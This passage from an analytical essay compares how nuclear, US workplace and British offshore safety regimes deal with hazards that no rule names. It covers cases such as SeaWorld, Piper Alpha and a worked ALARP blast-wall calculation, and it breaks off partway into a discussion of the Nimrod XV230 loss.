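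FLEX planners start by assuming that an external event has cut off alternating-current power and the normal means of removing heat at every reactor on the site. They then work out how to restore water and power. If a portable pump survives the event and the staff can connect it, it is as useful after something nobody has thought of as it is after a tornado or a tsunami.

Those conditions reintroduce the hazard list. To decide where to store the pumps, planners consider earthquakes, floods, storms, and extremes of snow, ice, cold and heat. If they underestimate a flood, they may lose the portable pumps along with the installed ones. The plans also assume that the reactors have shut down safely, that the usual minimum staff is available and that no further failure occurs.

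The National Research Council found that the plan for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania also assumed that the batteries would survive. Batteries run the instruments and valves. If they and all other power fail, operators may have only a few hours to prevent core damage, which could be too little time to connect portable equipment. At Fukushima, such equipment would have been more likely to help at the second and third reactors than at the first. Once fuel is damaged, radiation may also keep workers away from the connection points. The council wanted operators to be able to improvise too, as workers at Fukushima did when they powered instruments with car batteries.

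In 2019 the NRC made the main requirements permanent in a rule on *mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, which NRC's *Fukushima Issues* lists as 10 CFR 50.155. Its staff had proposed requiring companies to protect the equipment against the floods and earthquakes estimated in new studies of each site, but the commissioners voted three to two to omit that requirement. The majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant under existing powers, while the dissenters thought the decision abandoned a central lesson of Fukushima. The dissenters had the better argument, since equipment meant for unforeseen events should at least survive the floods and earthquakes that studies have already estimated.

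### Part 53

New licensing rules, known as Part 53, came into force on 29 April 2026, and companies may use them instead of the older rules. The older rules assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water, but many new designs use gas, molten salt or liquid metal. A limit on the temperature of zirconium cladding, for example, is of little use for a reactor without such cladding. According to NRC (2026), applicants will no longer need exemptions from requirements written for another technology.

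Part 53 drops the general design criteria. Instead, the applicant must assess what could go wrong with its own design (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Under eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, the applicant uses a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation or a mixture of the two to look for equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards that might release radioactive material. From these it selects the events it will design for, ranging from those it expects to those it considers very unlikely, and it must revisit the analysis at least every five years.

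The new method keeps part of the old one, since at least one of the selected events must be a design-basis accident, which the applicant analyses conservatively and counting only on equipment in the highest safety class. A person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area must receive no more than 25 rem of radiation over two hours, about forty times what an average American receives in a year. For the other events, the applicant doesn't have to assume a single failure if it can show sufficient protection in other ways, but it may not rely on only one feature or one human action. Safety equipment must still withstand natural hazards up to a set level, so a company could repeat the mistake made at Fukushima of setting that level too low.

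The applicant also proposes the measures by which the NRC will judge the remaining risk. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires only that these be "acceptable to" the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety. A company therefore argues for its own list of dangers and its own measures of risk, somewhat as an offshore operator does in a safety case. This makes it easier to include a danger peculiar to one design, which no general list would contain. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the company wants the licence and is the first to look for reasons to refuse it.

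New designs make that search harder. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from a group that favours advanced reactors, notes that experience with large water-cooled plants may apply only in part to these designs. That is a good reason not to force the old criteria on them, but also a reason to be careful with their risk assessments, which have much less operating history to use in estimating failure rates and identifying unexpected problems.

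Industry groups complained that early drafts of Part 53 were longer and more burdensome than the rules they were meant to improve on, while safety advocates worry more about what flexible wording allows. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, raised this objection to the Energy Department's separate directives for experimental reactors. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, said the department had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that are hard to enforce. Part 53 is more exacting than the standards Lyman describes, and the NRC still reviews every application, but it raises the same question of who can tell whether "an appropriate level of safety" has been met.

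The answer depends on the reviewers, because an inexperienced reviewer can check a fixed limit of 2,200°F more easily than a risk measure that the applicant has designed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has been losing staff and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

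## The general duty clause in US workplace safety law

An American employer often learns what the general duty clause required only after an accident, when OSHA issues a citation, whereas under Part 53 a company and the NRC settle what "an appropriate level of safety" means before anyone builds the reactor. An employer that disputes the citation goes before an administrative law judge of the independent federal Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, and can then appeal to the courts. OSHA has to prove its case, while an offshore operator in Britain has to show in advance that its platform is safe.

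### A burst pipe at a gas well

In December 2022, several contractors were servicing a gas well in San Augustine County, Texas. One of them, TCP Specialists, lowered tools into the well on a cable. Other companies supplied the pipes and controlled the pressure, which had nearly doubled that day. The site supervisor told one of the other contractors to release the pressure. That contractor's supervisor opened a valve without checking that another valve was fully shut, and the surge burst a corroded pipe. The flailing pipe killed two people and hospitalized a TCP employee.

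TCP had not supplied the pipe or opened the valve, but OSHA cited it for letting its own employees stand too close. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the citation in June 2026. Henderson (2026), in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor*, wrote for the court and went through the same four elements as Stille's memorandum:

- *A hazard in the workplace.* TCP's employees stood near the valves and pressurized pipes while another contractor released the pressure.
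- *Recognition by the employer or its industry.* A TCP supervisor testified that he knew a pipe could rupture and whip around, and the law attributes a supervisor's knowledge to the company.
- *Actual or likely death or serious harm.* The accident itself proved this.
- *A feasible remedy.* TCP could have kept its employees 100 feet away.

The 100-foot figure came from OSHA's expert, a safety consultant with about 35 years in the oil and gas industry. He testified that employers routinely keep people that far back unless they have essential work to do, and that neither TCP employee inside the zone needed to be there. Nobody beyond 100 feet was hurt. TCP pointed out that pipe fragments had landed farther away, but the administrative law judge was not persuaded, and the appeals court deferred to him. OSHA had also proposed tying down the pipe, but the judge rejected that remedy because TCP had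 no authority over it. He set the penalty at $6,250.

TCP also argued that the clause was unconstitutionally vague. It said pressurized equipment is everywhere in its industry, so an employer could not tell when standing near it would break the law. Henderson replied that the citation concerned only standing near the equipment while pressure was being released. Earlier decisions had found little fair-notice problem where a hazard was preventable and a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the remedy was required.

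According to a footnote, the ruling does not require a 100-foot zone for every release of pressure, so the case gives other contractors less guidance than a numerical rule would. It still gives them some, because the 100-foot distance was already common in the industry. In effect, the clause made a widespread custom binding on a company that had ignored it. This is useful, but it depends on somebody having already worked out the safe practice.

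### Preventable hazards

The Act requires workplaces to be "free" from recognized hazards. In *National Realty & Construction Co. v. OSHRC* (1973), the D.C. Circuit rejected a literal reading of that requirement, which would have made employers answerable for every accident involving a recognized hazard. A foreman had died when the loader he was riding on went off a ramp, and the company said it had a policy against such rides. The court set the citation aside because OSHA had not shown what more the company should have done.

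*SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (Rogers, 2014), a later D.C. Circuit decision, explains that Congress meant the duty to be "an achievable one", so employers must exclude all preventable hazardous conduct, but not conduct too bizarre for anyone to plan against. In 1986 the Review Commission applied the same principle to Pelron, a chemical manufacturer that had suffered an explosion. An administrative law judge had defined the hazard as the possibility of unreacted ethylene oxide accumulating. The Commission threw out the case because nobody who works with the chemical can rule out that possibility.

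For a new hazard, OSHA therefore needs to know about a remedy as well as the danger. If scientists have shown that a process makes people ill but nobody has found a feasible way to make it safer, the fourth element is missing.

### Untested bolts

The second element, recognition, sets a stricter limit on how far the clause extends to new dangers. In May 2018 a crew leader for Henkels & McCoy, a utility maintenance company, was pulling old poles out of the ground in Jacksonville, Florida. He sat on a *digger derrick*, a truck with a boom and an operator's chair mounted on a pedestal. Eighteen bolts held the boom and chair to the pedestal, and one sheared off. An apprentice checked the others and found none loose, so the crew leader went back to work. The boom then came away and threw him to the pavement, and he died of his injuries.

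The manufacturer's manual instructed owners to test the bolts every year with a torque wrench, which measures tightness. Each bolt had to hold at least 292.5 foot-pounds, which is 90% of its installation tightness of 325. The manufacturer also warned, on a label on the machine, that failure to inspect and properly torque the bolts could lead to death. Henkels had stopped doing the tests in 2007, when it hired an inspection company. It left the tests out of the contract because it planned to keep doing them itself, but it never did.

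Five months after the death, a recall notice warned that the bolts on this model could break. Henkels argued that a design defect had caused the accident. Its expert testified that the connection was too weak, that torque testing would not have revealed the weakness, and that looser bolts might have been safer.

The Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument in April 2026, in an unpublished opinion. Luck (2026), in *Henkels & McCoy, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, wrote that the clause concerns the hazard, not the particular accident. OSHA had to show that Henkels exposed its workers to a recognized danger that testing would have materially reduced. The warning label proved that the danger was recognized, and OSHA's expert said that a test lets a weak bolt fail in safe conditions. The court left the $12,934 penalty in place.

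This approach clearly helps prevention, because OSHA could have cited Henkels for the untested bolts before anybody died. But if Henkels's expert was right, the crew leader died from a defect that the company did not know about, and OSHA could not have cited Henkels for that defect in May 2018 unless others in the industry had recognized it. Henkels was liable because it had neglected a different precaution on the same bolts.

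### Butter flavouring

Diacetyl is a chemical that gives butter much of its flavour, and manufacturers used it in microwave popcorn. In May 2000 a doctor told Missouri's health department about eight former workers from one popcorn plant who had severe, irreversible lung disease. Kathleen Kreiss and colleagues at NIOSH examined the plant's current workers and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002 that these workers had obstructed airways at 3.3 times the expected rate. OSHA had no exposure limit for diacetyl. Food regulators considered it safe to eat, but that is little evidence that breathing its vapour all day is safe.

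The general duty already applied to the plant, but OSHA would have had trouble proving that popcorn makers recognized the hazard in 2000. Chemical companies may have known more, because a 1993 study for BASF had found lung damage in rats that inhaled diacetyl, though it was not published at the time. It is debatable whether a supplier's private knowledge counts as recognition by a customer's industry, and in any case an inspector can't cite a study that nobody outside the company has seen.

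After the 2002 paper and a NIOSH alert in 2003, recognition was much easier to prove. But OSHA did not begin a national inspection programme for microwave popcorn plants until 2007. That year it turned down two unions' request for an emergency standard. It began work on an ordinary standard but never proposed it, and the list of planned rules in J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) does not include diacetyl.

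| Control on diacetyl | Date | Time since the first cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Federal inspection programme, under which inspectors could use the general duty | 2007 | About seven years |
| California's standard for flavourings containing diacetyl | December 2010 | More than ten years |
| Federal exposure limit | None | 26 years so far |

The first interval is an estimate, because an inspection programme is not a binding control and a local office could have acted earlier. The clause probably contributed little to the later improvement. NIOSH had advised the Missouri plant on ventilation, a jury awarded one sick worker and his wife $20 million against flavouring companies in 2004, and several large popcorn makers announced in 2007 that they would stop using diacetyl.

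Some companies replaced diacetyl with a close chemical relative, 2,3-pentanedione, which was later found to also damage the airways of laboratory animals. California's standard names diacetyl, so it does not cover a product that contains only the substitute, but the general duty covers such a product once employers know about the animal studies. In 2016 NIOSH recommended limits for both chemicals, but according to Stille's memorandum, OSHA can't base a case solely on a reading above a recommended limit.

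The general duty clause covered diacetyl seven years before OSHA seriously tried to enforce it. At first the problem was a lack of knowledge, which no wording of the clause could have fixed. After 2003, OSHA had that knowledge but was slow to act on it.

### When a standard already exists

An employer that follows a specific standard is normally not also held to the general duty, as Sigel noted, but the D.C. Circuit limited this rule in *UAW v. General Dynamics* (1987). Employees of an army tank manufacturer had used a solvent in enclosed spaces, and OSHA had an exposure limit for that solvent. The court held that an employer who knows a standard is inadequate to protect its workers must do more than the standard requires.

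Suppose the legal limit for a solvent is 50 ppm and two plants both measure 30. The first plant's doctor has found nerve damage among the workers and told the managers, so the plant may be breaking the law even though it is below the limit. The second plant has never examined its workers and can probably rely on the limit. The workers face the same danger at both plants, but the law puts the heavier burden on the company that checked its workers' health. OSHA can reduce this unfairness by writing to the second plant about the evidence, which would make it hard for the managers to claim ignorance later.

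More often there is no standard. Heat is the best current example. NIOSH recommended a federal heat standard in 1972, but OSHA didn't propose one until August 2024. According to J. J. Keller, the agency now plans to revise the proposal in December 2026 and finish it in October 2027. Inspectors have used the general duty clause in the meantime, and The National Law Review's *Still Hot in Here* counts nearly 350 heat citations under it since 1986. The clause will therefore have been applied to heat for at least 41 years before a standard is likely to be finished.

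However, 350 citations in about forty years is only about nine a year nationwide. Heat accounted for 6% of federal inspections over the last five years, according to The National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026). At roughly 30,000 inspections a year, that is about 9,000 heat inspections over that period. Even if all 350 citations came from those five years, fewer than one heat inspection in 25 would have led to a citation. Some employers no doubt had adequate precautions, but violations are also difficult to prove. In 2019 the Review Commission dismissed a citation against A. H. Sturgill Roofing over a worker who died after collapsing from heat on his first day, because OSHA had proved neither that the heat was excessive nor that a feasible remedy existed.

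In April 2026 OSHA responded to such difficulties with more detailed instructions. Inspectors must record the heat index, humidity and wind speed before they draft a citation, and they have an eleven-point checklist for judging an employer's precautions. The checklist doesn't bind employers as a standard would, but they can read it to see what an inspector will look for, which makes the vague duty a little more like a list.

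### Killer whales

In February 2010, a killer whale called Tilikum dragged Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando, into the pool during a show and killed her. No OSHA standard mentions killer whales, so OSHA cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and said that trainers should work behind barriers or at a minimum distance. It proposed a $70,000 penalty for a wilful violation, but the administrative law judge found that the violation was serious rather than wilful and reduced the penalty to $7,000.

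SeaWorld argued that it had dealt with the danger through a safety programme that rewarded the whales for good behaviour and taught trainers to notice signs of aggression. Rogers, writing for the majority, treated the programme as evidence against the company. SeaWorld let only experienced trainers work close to Tilikum, who had already killed a trainer at another park, and it kept guests at a distance. Its incident reports described whales that had lunged at trainers or pulled them into the water, sometimes with no warning signs. The company had therefore recognized the hazard and knew that its precautions did not always work.

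Under this reasoning, a company that carefully records its near misses gives OSHA proof that it recognized the hazard, which makes the case against it easier to prove than one against a company that keeps no records. An AI developer whose own tests revealed a danger would be in the same position. OSHA can instead show that the rest of the industry recognized the hazard, but that is little help if only a few companies do the work.

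SeaWorld also said that close contact was part of the job. The majority disagreed, mainly because SeaWorld had stopped all deep-water performances with the whales after Brancheau's death and had put distance between Tilikum and his trainers. The shows continued, and the company never claimed that its profits had suffered.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court and now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the Pelron decision meant that OSHA could not use the clause against the normal activities of an industry. OSHA accepted that it could not ban tackling in football or speed in motor racing, and he saw no reasonable distinction between those and a whale show. In most industries, OSHA can make production safer without forbidding the product, but in a sport or a show "the product is the production". Congress, state governments and the courts could still restrict dangerous performances,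 but Kavanaugh objected to the Labor Department doing so under a vague clause from 1970.

Rogers answered that Pelron concerned hazards that nobody could prevent, and that SeaWorld had not raised the comparison with football before the Commission. The second answer is procedural and leaves Kavanaugh's question about football open. But the majority had the stronger argument on the facts, since SeaWorld had already shown it could run the shows without close contact.

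| Employer | Main evidence of recognition | Remedy | Penalty | From accident to appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP Specialists | A supervisor's testimony | 100-foot buffer zone | $6,250 | Three and a half years |
| Henkels & McCoy | The manufacturer's warning label | Yearly torque tests | $12,934 | Nearly eight years |
| SeaWorld | Its own protocols and incident reports | Barriers or minimum distance | $7,000 | Just over four years |

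All three cases followed a fatal accident, though the law did not require one. They are not a representative sample, because few employers take a citation as far as an appeals court. The penalties are small for companies of any size, so the order to correct the hazard usually matters more. But correction can take years, because an employer who contests a citation in good faith need not correct the hazard until the Commission's order is final.

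### The proposal to exempt inherent risks

On 1 July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt much of Kavanaugh's position. Under OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), an employer would not have to remove a hazard if three conditions held:

- the risky activity is integral to the essential function of a professional or performance-based occupation;
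- the employer cannot eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity;
- the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard without changing the nature of the activity.

The proposal gives a non-exhaustive list of six sectors where this may apply, including live entertainment, animal handling, professional sports, combat simulation training and dangerous journalism.

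OSHA relies on the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to block OSHA's rule on Covid-19 vaccination and testing. The argument is hard to reconcile with OSHA's own estimate that the exemption would affect about 1,500 employees and save their employers about $514,000 a year. OSHA would presumably reply that the power becomes significant if a future administration uses it against whole sports.

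Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, criticizes the proposal in The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law*. She objects that OSHA could extend the open-ended list to other industries, and that employers' lawyers are already encouraging their clients to ask for this. Logging and roofing are dangerous by nature too, which in her view is a reason for more protection. She also points out that OSHA can avoid cases like SeaWorld without a new rule by declining to bring them.

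John Surma (2025), a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, argues in *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* that the critics have misunderstood the proposal. He stresses that it covers only activities integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, so OSHA could still use the clause against heat or violence in most workplaces. He says the change would give the affected industries clearer notice, but concedes that it could weaken deterrence and that people will argue over words such as "integral".

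Surma is probably right that few workers would lose protection at first. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* gives OSHA's estimate of workers affected as at least 115,000, but that is roughly the total number of people in the main occupations concerned, and OSHA expects the rule to affect about 1% of them. McFerran's worry about the wording is still justified, because an employer who may choose how to describe an activity can make almost any hazard look inherent. For example, a barrier between trainers and whales would abolish SeaWorld's activity if it is described as a show in which trainers touch whales, but not if it is described simply as a whale show.

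OSHA extended the comment period to 1 November 2025, and its July 2026 agenda still listed the exemption as a proposal. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) and J. J. Keller both reported that hearings in August 2026 would cover the exemption, but the official timetable, as set out in Keeling's *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (2026), lists four hearings, none on the general duty clause.

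## Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

Since 1974 British employers have had a general duty to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". On North Sea oil platforms that duty at first applied only in part, alongside detailed regulations that Parliament had authorised in 1971. After the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, Britain replaced this mixture with a system based on safety cases, in which each operator has to argue, with evidence, that its installation is safe enough.

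### Detailed rules for the North Sea

The detailed regulations followed an earlier accident, the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem in December 1965, which killed thirteen people. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) explains that drilling licences at the time required companies to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister simply told them to follow the industry's own code. The inquiry into the accident wanted rules with legal force, but warned that generalisations about such a large and complex industry could be "inapt and dangerous".

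Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act in 1971, and ministers made eleven sets of regulations under it between 1972 and 1980. The first ones covered matters such as registration and logbooks. Regulations on working safety followed only in 1976, and those on well control only in 1980, four years after the Piper field began producing oil.

The rules also reflected past accidents. Apart from helicopter crashes, the worst accidents in British waters had been structural failures. According to *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995), the authorities therefore concentrated on certifying structures and specifying equipment, and gave less attention to fires that spread.

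Onshore, the law was moving the other way. Lord Robens's committee concluded in 1972 that Britain had too much safety law and that much of it was irrelevant to real accidents. In one example, 140 building sites had 270 accidents in 1966, and only 19% of these involved a breach of the law. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the rules were good and everybody obeyed them, most of the remaining accidents would also involve no breach. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put general duties at the centre of the law and created a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

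In 1977 the government extended the employer's general duty under the 1974 Act to offshore work but kept the regulations made under the 1971 Act. Piper Alpha therefore operated under both a list and a general duty. The Department of Energy, which also issued drilling licences, enforced both. Allison writes that the 1974 Act had not applied offshore before the Piper Alpha disaster, but Paterson cites the order that applied part of it.

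### 6 July 1988

That evening, one of Piper Alpha's two pumps for condensate, a liquid that separates from natural gas, stopped working. The night crew started the other one, not knowing that maintenance workers had replaced its safety valve with a hand-tightened cover. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* reports that the paperwork lay unseen on a manager's desk. The cover leaked, and the gas exploded.

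The explosion damaged the control room and disabled emergency systems. Two other platforms kept pumping oil and gas into shared pipelines, which fed the fire. High-pressure gas pipelines then burst. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers. Pape records in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* that most of them died from fumes in the accommodation block, where people were unsure whether to stay or leave.

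Piper Alpha had a *permit-to-work* system, a written procedure for keeping equipment out of use during repairs, but staff often ignored it. The disaster came from a half-finished pump repair, a poor handover between shifts and the failure of another pump. Such a combination is hard to find by checking each piece of equipment against its own rule. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and June 1988 (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) but missed most of what the later inquiry found.

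A worker had died in 1987 after an earlier breakdown of the permit system, and Occidental, the platform's operator, had paid a fine. Reports had also warned its managers that a major fire would be "almost impossible to fight", according to Energy Voice. As at Fukushima, people who could have acted on the warning did not accept it.

### Lord Cullen's diagnosis

The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. He published his report on 12 November 1990 and blamed Occidental and its regulator. He found that the company's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe and had not prepared anybody for a major emergency. He called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety".

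Cullen also thought detailed regulations were part of the problem. According to Paterson, he believed they encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of studying their own workplaces, and dealt badly with dangers arising from how components interact.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them the same day. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised the main ones in a statement that Hansard (1990) records:

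- every operator should write a safety case for each installation, and the regulator should decide whether to accept it;
- new regulations should mostly set goals instead of prescribing measures;
- operators should audit their own safety management, and the regulator should check the audits;
- HSE should take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy.

Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against detailed rules than this programme suggests. The general duty had applied offshore for eleven years and had not prevented the disaster either. Enforcement was weak under both kinds of law. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, said the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that it now had 60 inspectors.

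The government then changed the regulator and its budget as well as the law. Barrell, who ran HSE's new offshore division, reports in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that annual funding was to rise from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95, and that the division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year. Any later improvement could be due as much to the extra inspectors as to the safety case.

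### Winning acceptance

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 came into force on 31 May 1993. Owners of existing installations had until November 1993 to submit their safety cases. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

An operator starts by identifying every hazard that could cause a *major accident*. The draft definition that Pape quotes is a list with a catch-all clause. The list covers fires, explosions, releases of dangerous substances, major structural damage, helicopter collisions and diving failures. The catch-all covers any other event arising from work that kills or seriously injures five or more people. HSE added it for accidents such as a crane dropping its load on a group of workers.

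The operator then estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it would harm. It may use *quantitative risk assessment*, which resembles the probabilistic method in the nuclear industry, but Pape accepts that tried engineering standards are sometimes more useful. Every platform needs a *temporary refuge*, where people can gather and decide whether to evacuate. The refuge should have to last at least an hour. HSE suggested one risk limit, which is that the chance of the refuge failing within the required time should normally be below one in a thousand a year.

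For each hazard, the operator must show that the risk is, or will be, *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. HSE's assessors raise their objections in "issue notes", and the most serious kind blocks acceptance until the operator deals with it. Acceptance means HSE is satisfied with the argument, but the operator remains responsible for safety. British onshore plants at the time had to submit a safety report but did not need the regulator to accept it.

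Once HSE has accepted the case, the operator must follow the procedures it describes and can be prosecuted if it does not. The operator must revise the case as often as necessary, and any revision that materially changes it needs HSE's acceptance again. The 1992 regulations also required operators to resubmit their cases every three years. HSE came to think that each round achieved less than the one before, and new regulations in 2005 replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years.

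Most British offshore installations now come under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, which implement a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. An operator must still have an accepted safety case and review it at least every five years. The 2015 regulations extend the definition of a major accident to include serious environmental damage that results from a safety accident, such as an oil spill after a blowout. Companies also need a corporate policy for preventing major accidents, an emergency response plan, and independent checks on equipment that is critical to safety or the environment.

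### Whether to build a blast wall

An operator deciding what is reasonably practicable may weigh a risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. Barrell explains that the operator has to prove it has done enough. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that a precaution is not reasonably practicable if there is a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the risk. An operator therefore cannot refuse a precaution merely because it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

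Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people work on a platform in two alternating crews. Each has a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an explosion, and a blast wall in front of the accommodation would reduce this to 1 in 5,000. The wall would lower each person's annual risk by 0.0003 and so prevent 0.06 deaths a year (0.0003 × 200). If the platform has 20 years left, the wall would prevent 1.2 deaths.

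The company values each death averted at £2 million, which makes the wall worth £2.4 million. It then multiplies this by a factor for gross disproportion. The law does not fix the factor, and here it is six. The company must therefore build the wall unless it would cost more than £14.4 million. (The sum ignores damage to the platform and does not discount future deaths.)

| Platform | Deaths averted | Most the company must spend | Cost of the wall | Must it build? |
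|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 20 years left | 1.2 | £14.4 million | £10 million | Yes |
| 200 people, 5 years left | 0.3 | £3.6 million | £10 million | No |
| 50 people, 20 years left | 0.3 | £3.6 million | £10 million | No |
| 50 people, 20 years, wall included in the original design | 0.3 | £3.6 million | £3 million | Yes |

Workers on the platform with five years left face the same danger each year as those on the platform with twenty, but the case for installing the wall to protect them is weaker. Pape accepts that ALARP allows such differences between installations, and says new designs should generally be safer because improvements are cheaper at the design stage.

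Like a nuclear risk assessment, the calculation leaves out any cause nobody has thought of, so it can make a worthwhile precaution look too expensive. If the wall in the first row cost £20 million, the company could refuse to build it. But if the analysts had overlooked a source of gas, and the wall would in fact prevent twice as many deaths, the limit would be £28.8 million and the company would have to build it.

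### The 1995 evaluation

HSE reviewed the new system before it was fully in force. Its report, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), combines three studies by researchers in Aberdeen with two by HSE staff.

| Study | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' views | 78 interviews at 21 operators and rig owners and four contractors | Broad support for safety cases |
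| Costs | Figures from 19 companies, scaled up to the whole industry | £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion by the end of 1995 |
| Workers' views | 1,102 questionnaires from people travelling offshore | 72% felt more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks |
| HSE's assessments | Records up to March 1995 | 588 serious issue notes, of which operators had resolved 545 |
| Predicted risk | Thirteen safety cases | Expected deaths fall from 4 to 1.19 a year once planned work is complete |

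Many managers complained about paperwork, but preparing the safety cases made up only £135 million of the £971 million in costs that the 19 companies reported for 1992 to 1995. About £780 million went on physical improvements, including £202 million on temporary refuges. The companies probably undercounted their managers' time, though the researchers thought correcting this would add only about £100 million.

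Managers nevertheless thought the changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more than the equipment. They said the work had directed attention and money to the largest risks. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others credited Cullen's report. Drilling companies were less convinced because the system had grown out of a disaster on a production platform. One manager objected to writing separate cases for identical rigs.

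HSE's objections led one operator to replace six mooring lines and another to withdraw its rig from the British market. But in a small sample, only about 10% of issue notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest produced clarifications or extra information. HSE argues that companies also made improvements because they knew assessors would examine their safety cases, which is plausible but hard to measure.

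The predicted 70% fall in deaths is the most striking result and the least secure. Operators and their contractors calculated the figures, and the operators wanted HSE to accept their safety cases. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and companies did some of the work on them for commercial reasons. Any hazard the analysts missed would be absent from both the "before" and "after" figures. The companies could identify less than £20 million in financial benefits up to 1995, whereas HSE had forecast £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006.

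### Provision for unlisted hazards

Wakeham told the Commons in March 1991 that installations varied too much for detailed rules to cover every situation. Operators should instead analyse the hazards "present or foreseeable" on their own platforms (Hansard, 1991). A danger peculiar to one platform therefore belongs in its safety case even if no regulation mentions it. Barrell adds that the operator has to consider how activities affect one another, which is where the old rules failed at Piper Alpha.

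There is some evidence that this search works. Several managers told the Aberdeen researchers that quantitative assessment had revealed risks they had not known about. However, most companies had hired contractors to do the assessment, and some managers rejected results that conflicted with their own experience.

The regulations also give other people a chance to find what the analysts missed. Barrell expected auditors to question a company's safety standards as well as check that staff followed them. Operators must consult elected safety representatives, who may notice dangers that managers overlook. In 1995, however, few representatives did much more than read the safety case. Almost a quarter of the workers surveyed thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE.

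If all of these people miss a hazard, the temporary refuge may still save lives. Like the portable pumps at nuclear plants, it can help regardless of what started the emergency. But its designers have to choose which fires and explosions it will withstand, so one more severe than they planned for could destroy it.

### Rules kept beside the safety case

Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules. New regulations in 1995 and 1996 mostly set goals for fire and explosion, management, and the design of installations and wells. Allison says they would revoke over 80% of the old prescriptive law. Some specific duties remained, such as having a manager in charge of each installation and using written permits for work that needs them. Managers told the Aberdeen researchers that they feared a gradual return to prescription, mainly because of the code of practice attached to the fire regulations.

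The clearest case for a specific rule was the emergency shutdown valve, which isolates a platform from the oil and gas in its pipelines. The government made these valves compulsory in 1989, about a year after Piper Alpha and more than a year before Cullen reported. The companies in the cost survey spent £465 million on them by the end of 1992. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 kept the requirement. Many platforms faced the same danger and engineers already knew the remedy, so there was little reason to make each operator work it out again.

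## Hazards that safety cases and goal-based rules missed

A safety case should reveal dangers that no regulation names. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air because of a hazard that the safety case included and the Ministry of Defence had rated "Tolerable".

### Nimrod XV230

The aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all fourteen people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried hot air from the engines.

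As at Piper Alpha, the danger lay in the combination, which on the Nimrod took twenty years to come about. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, dates the duct to about 1969, an extra air-conditioning unit to about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment to about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the duct and the valve that released the fuel were both working as designed.

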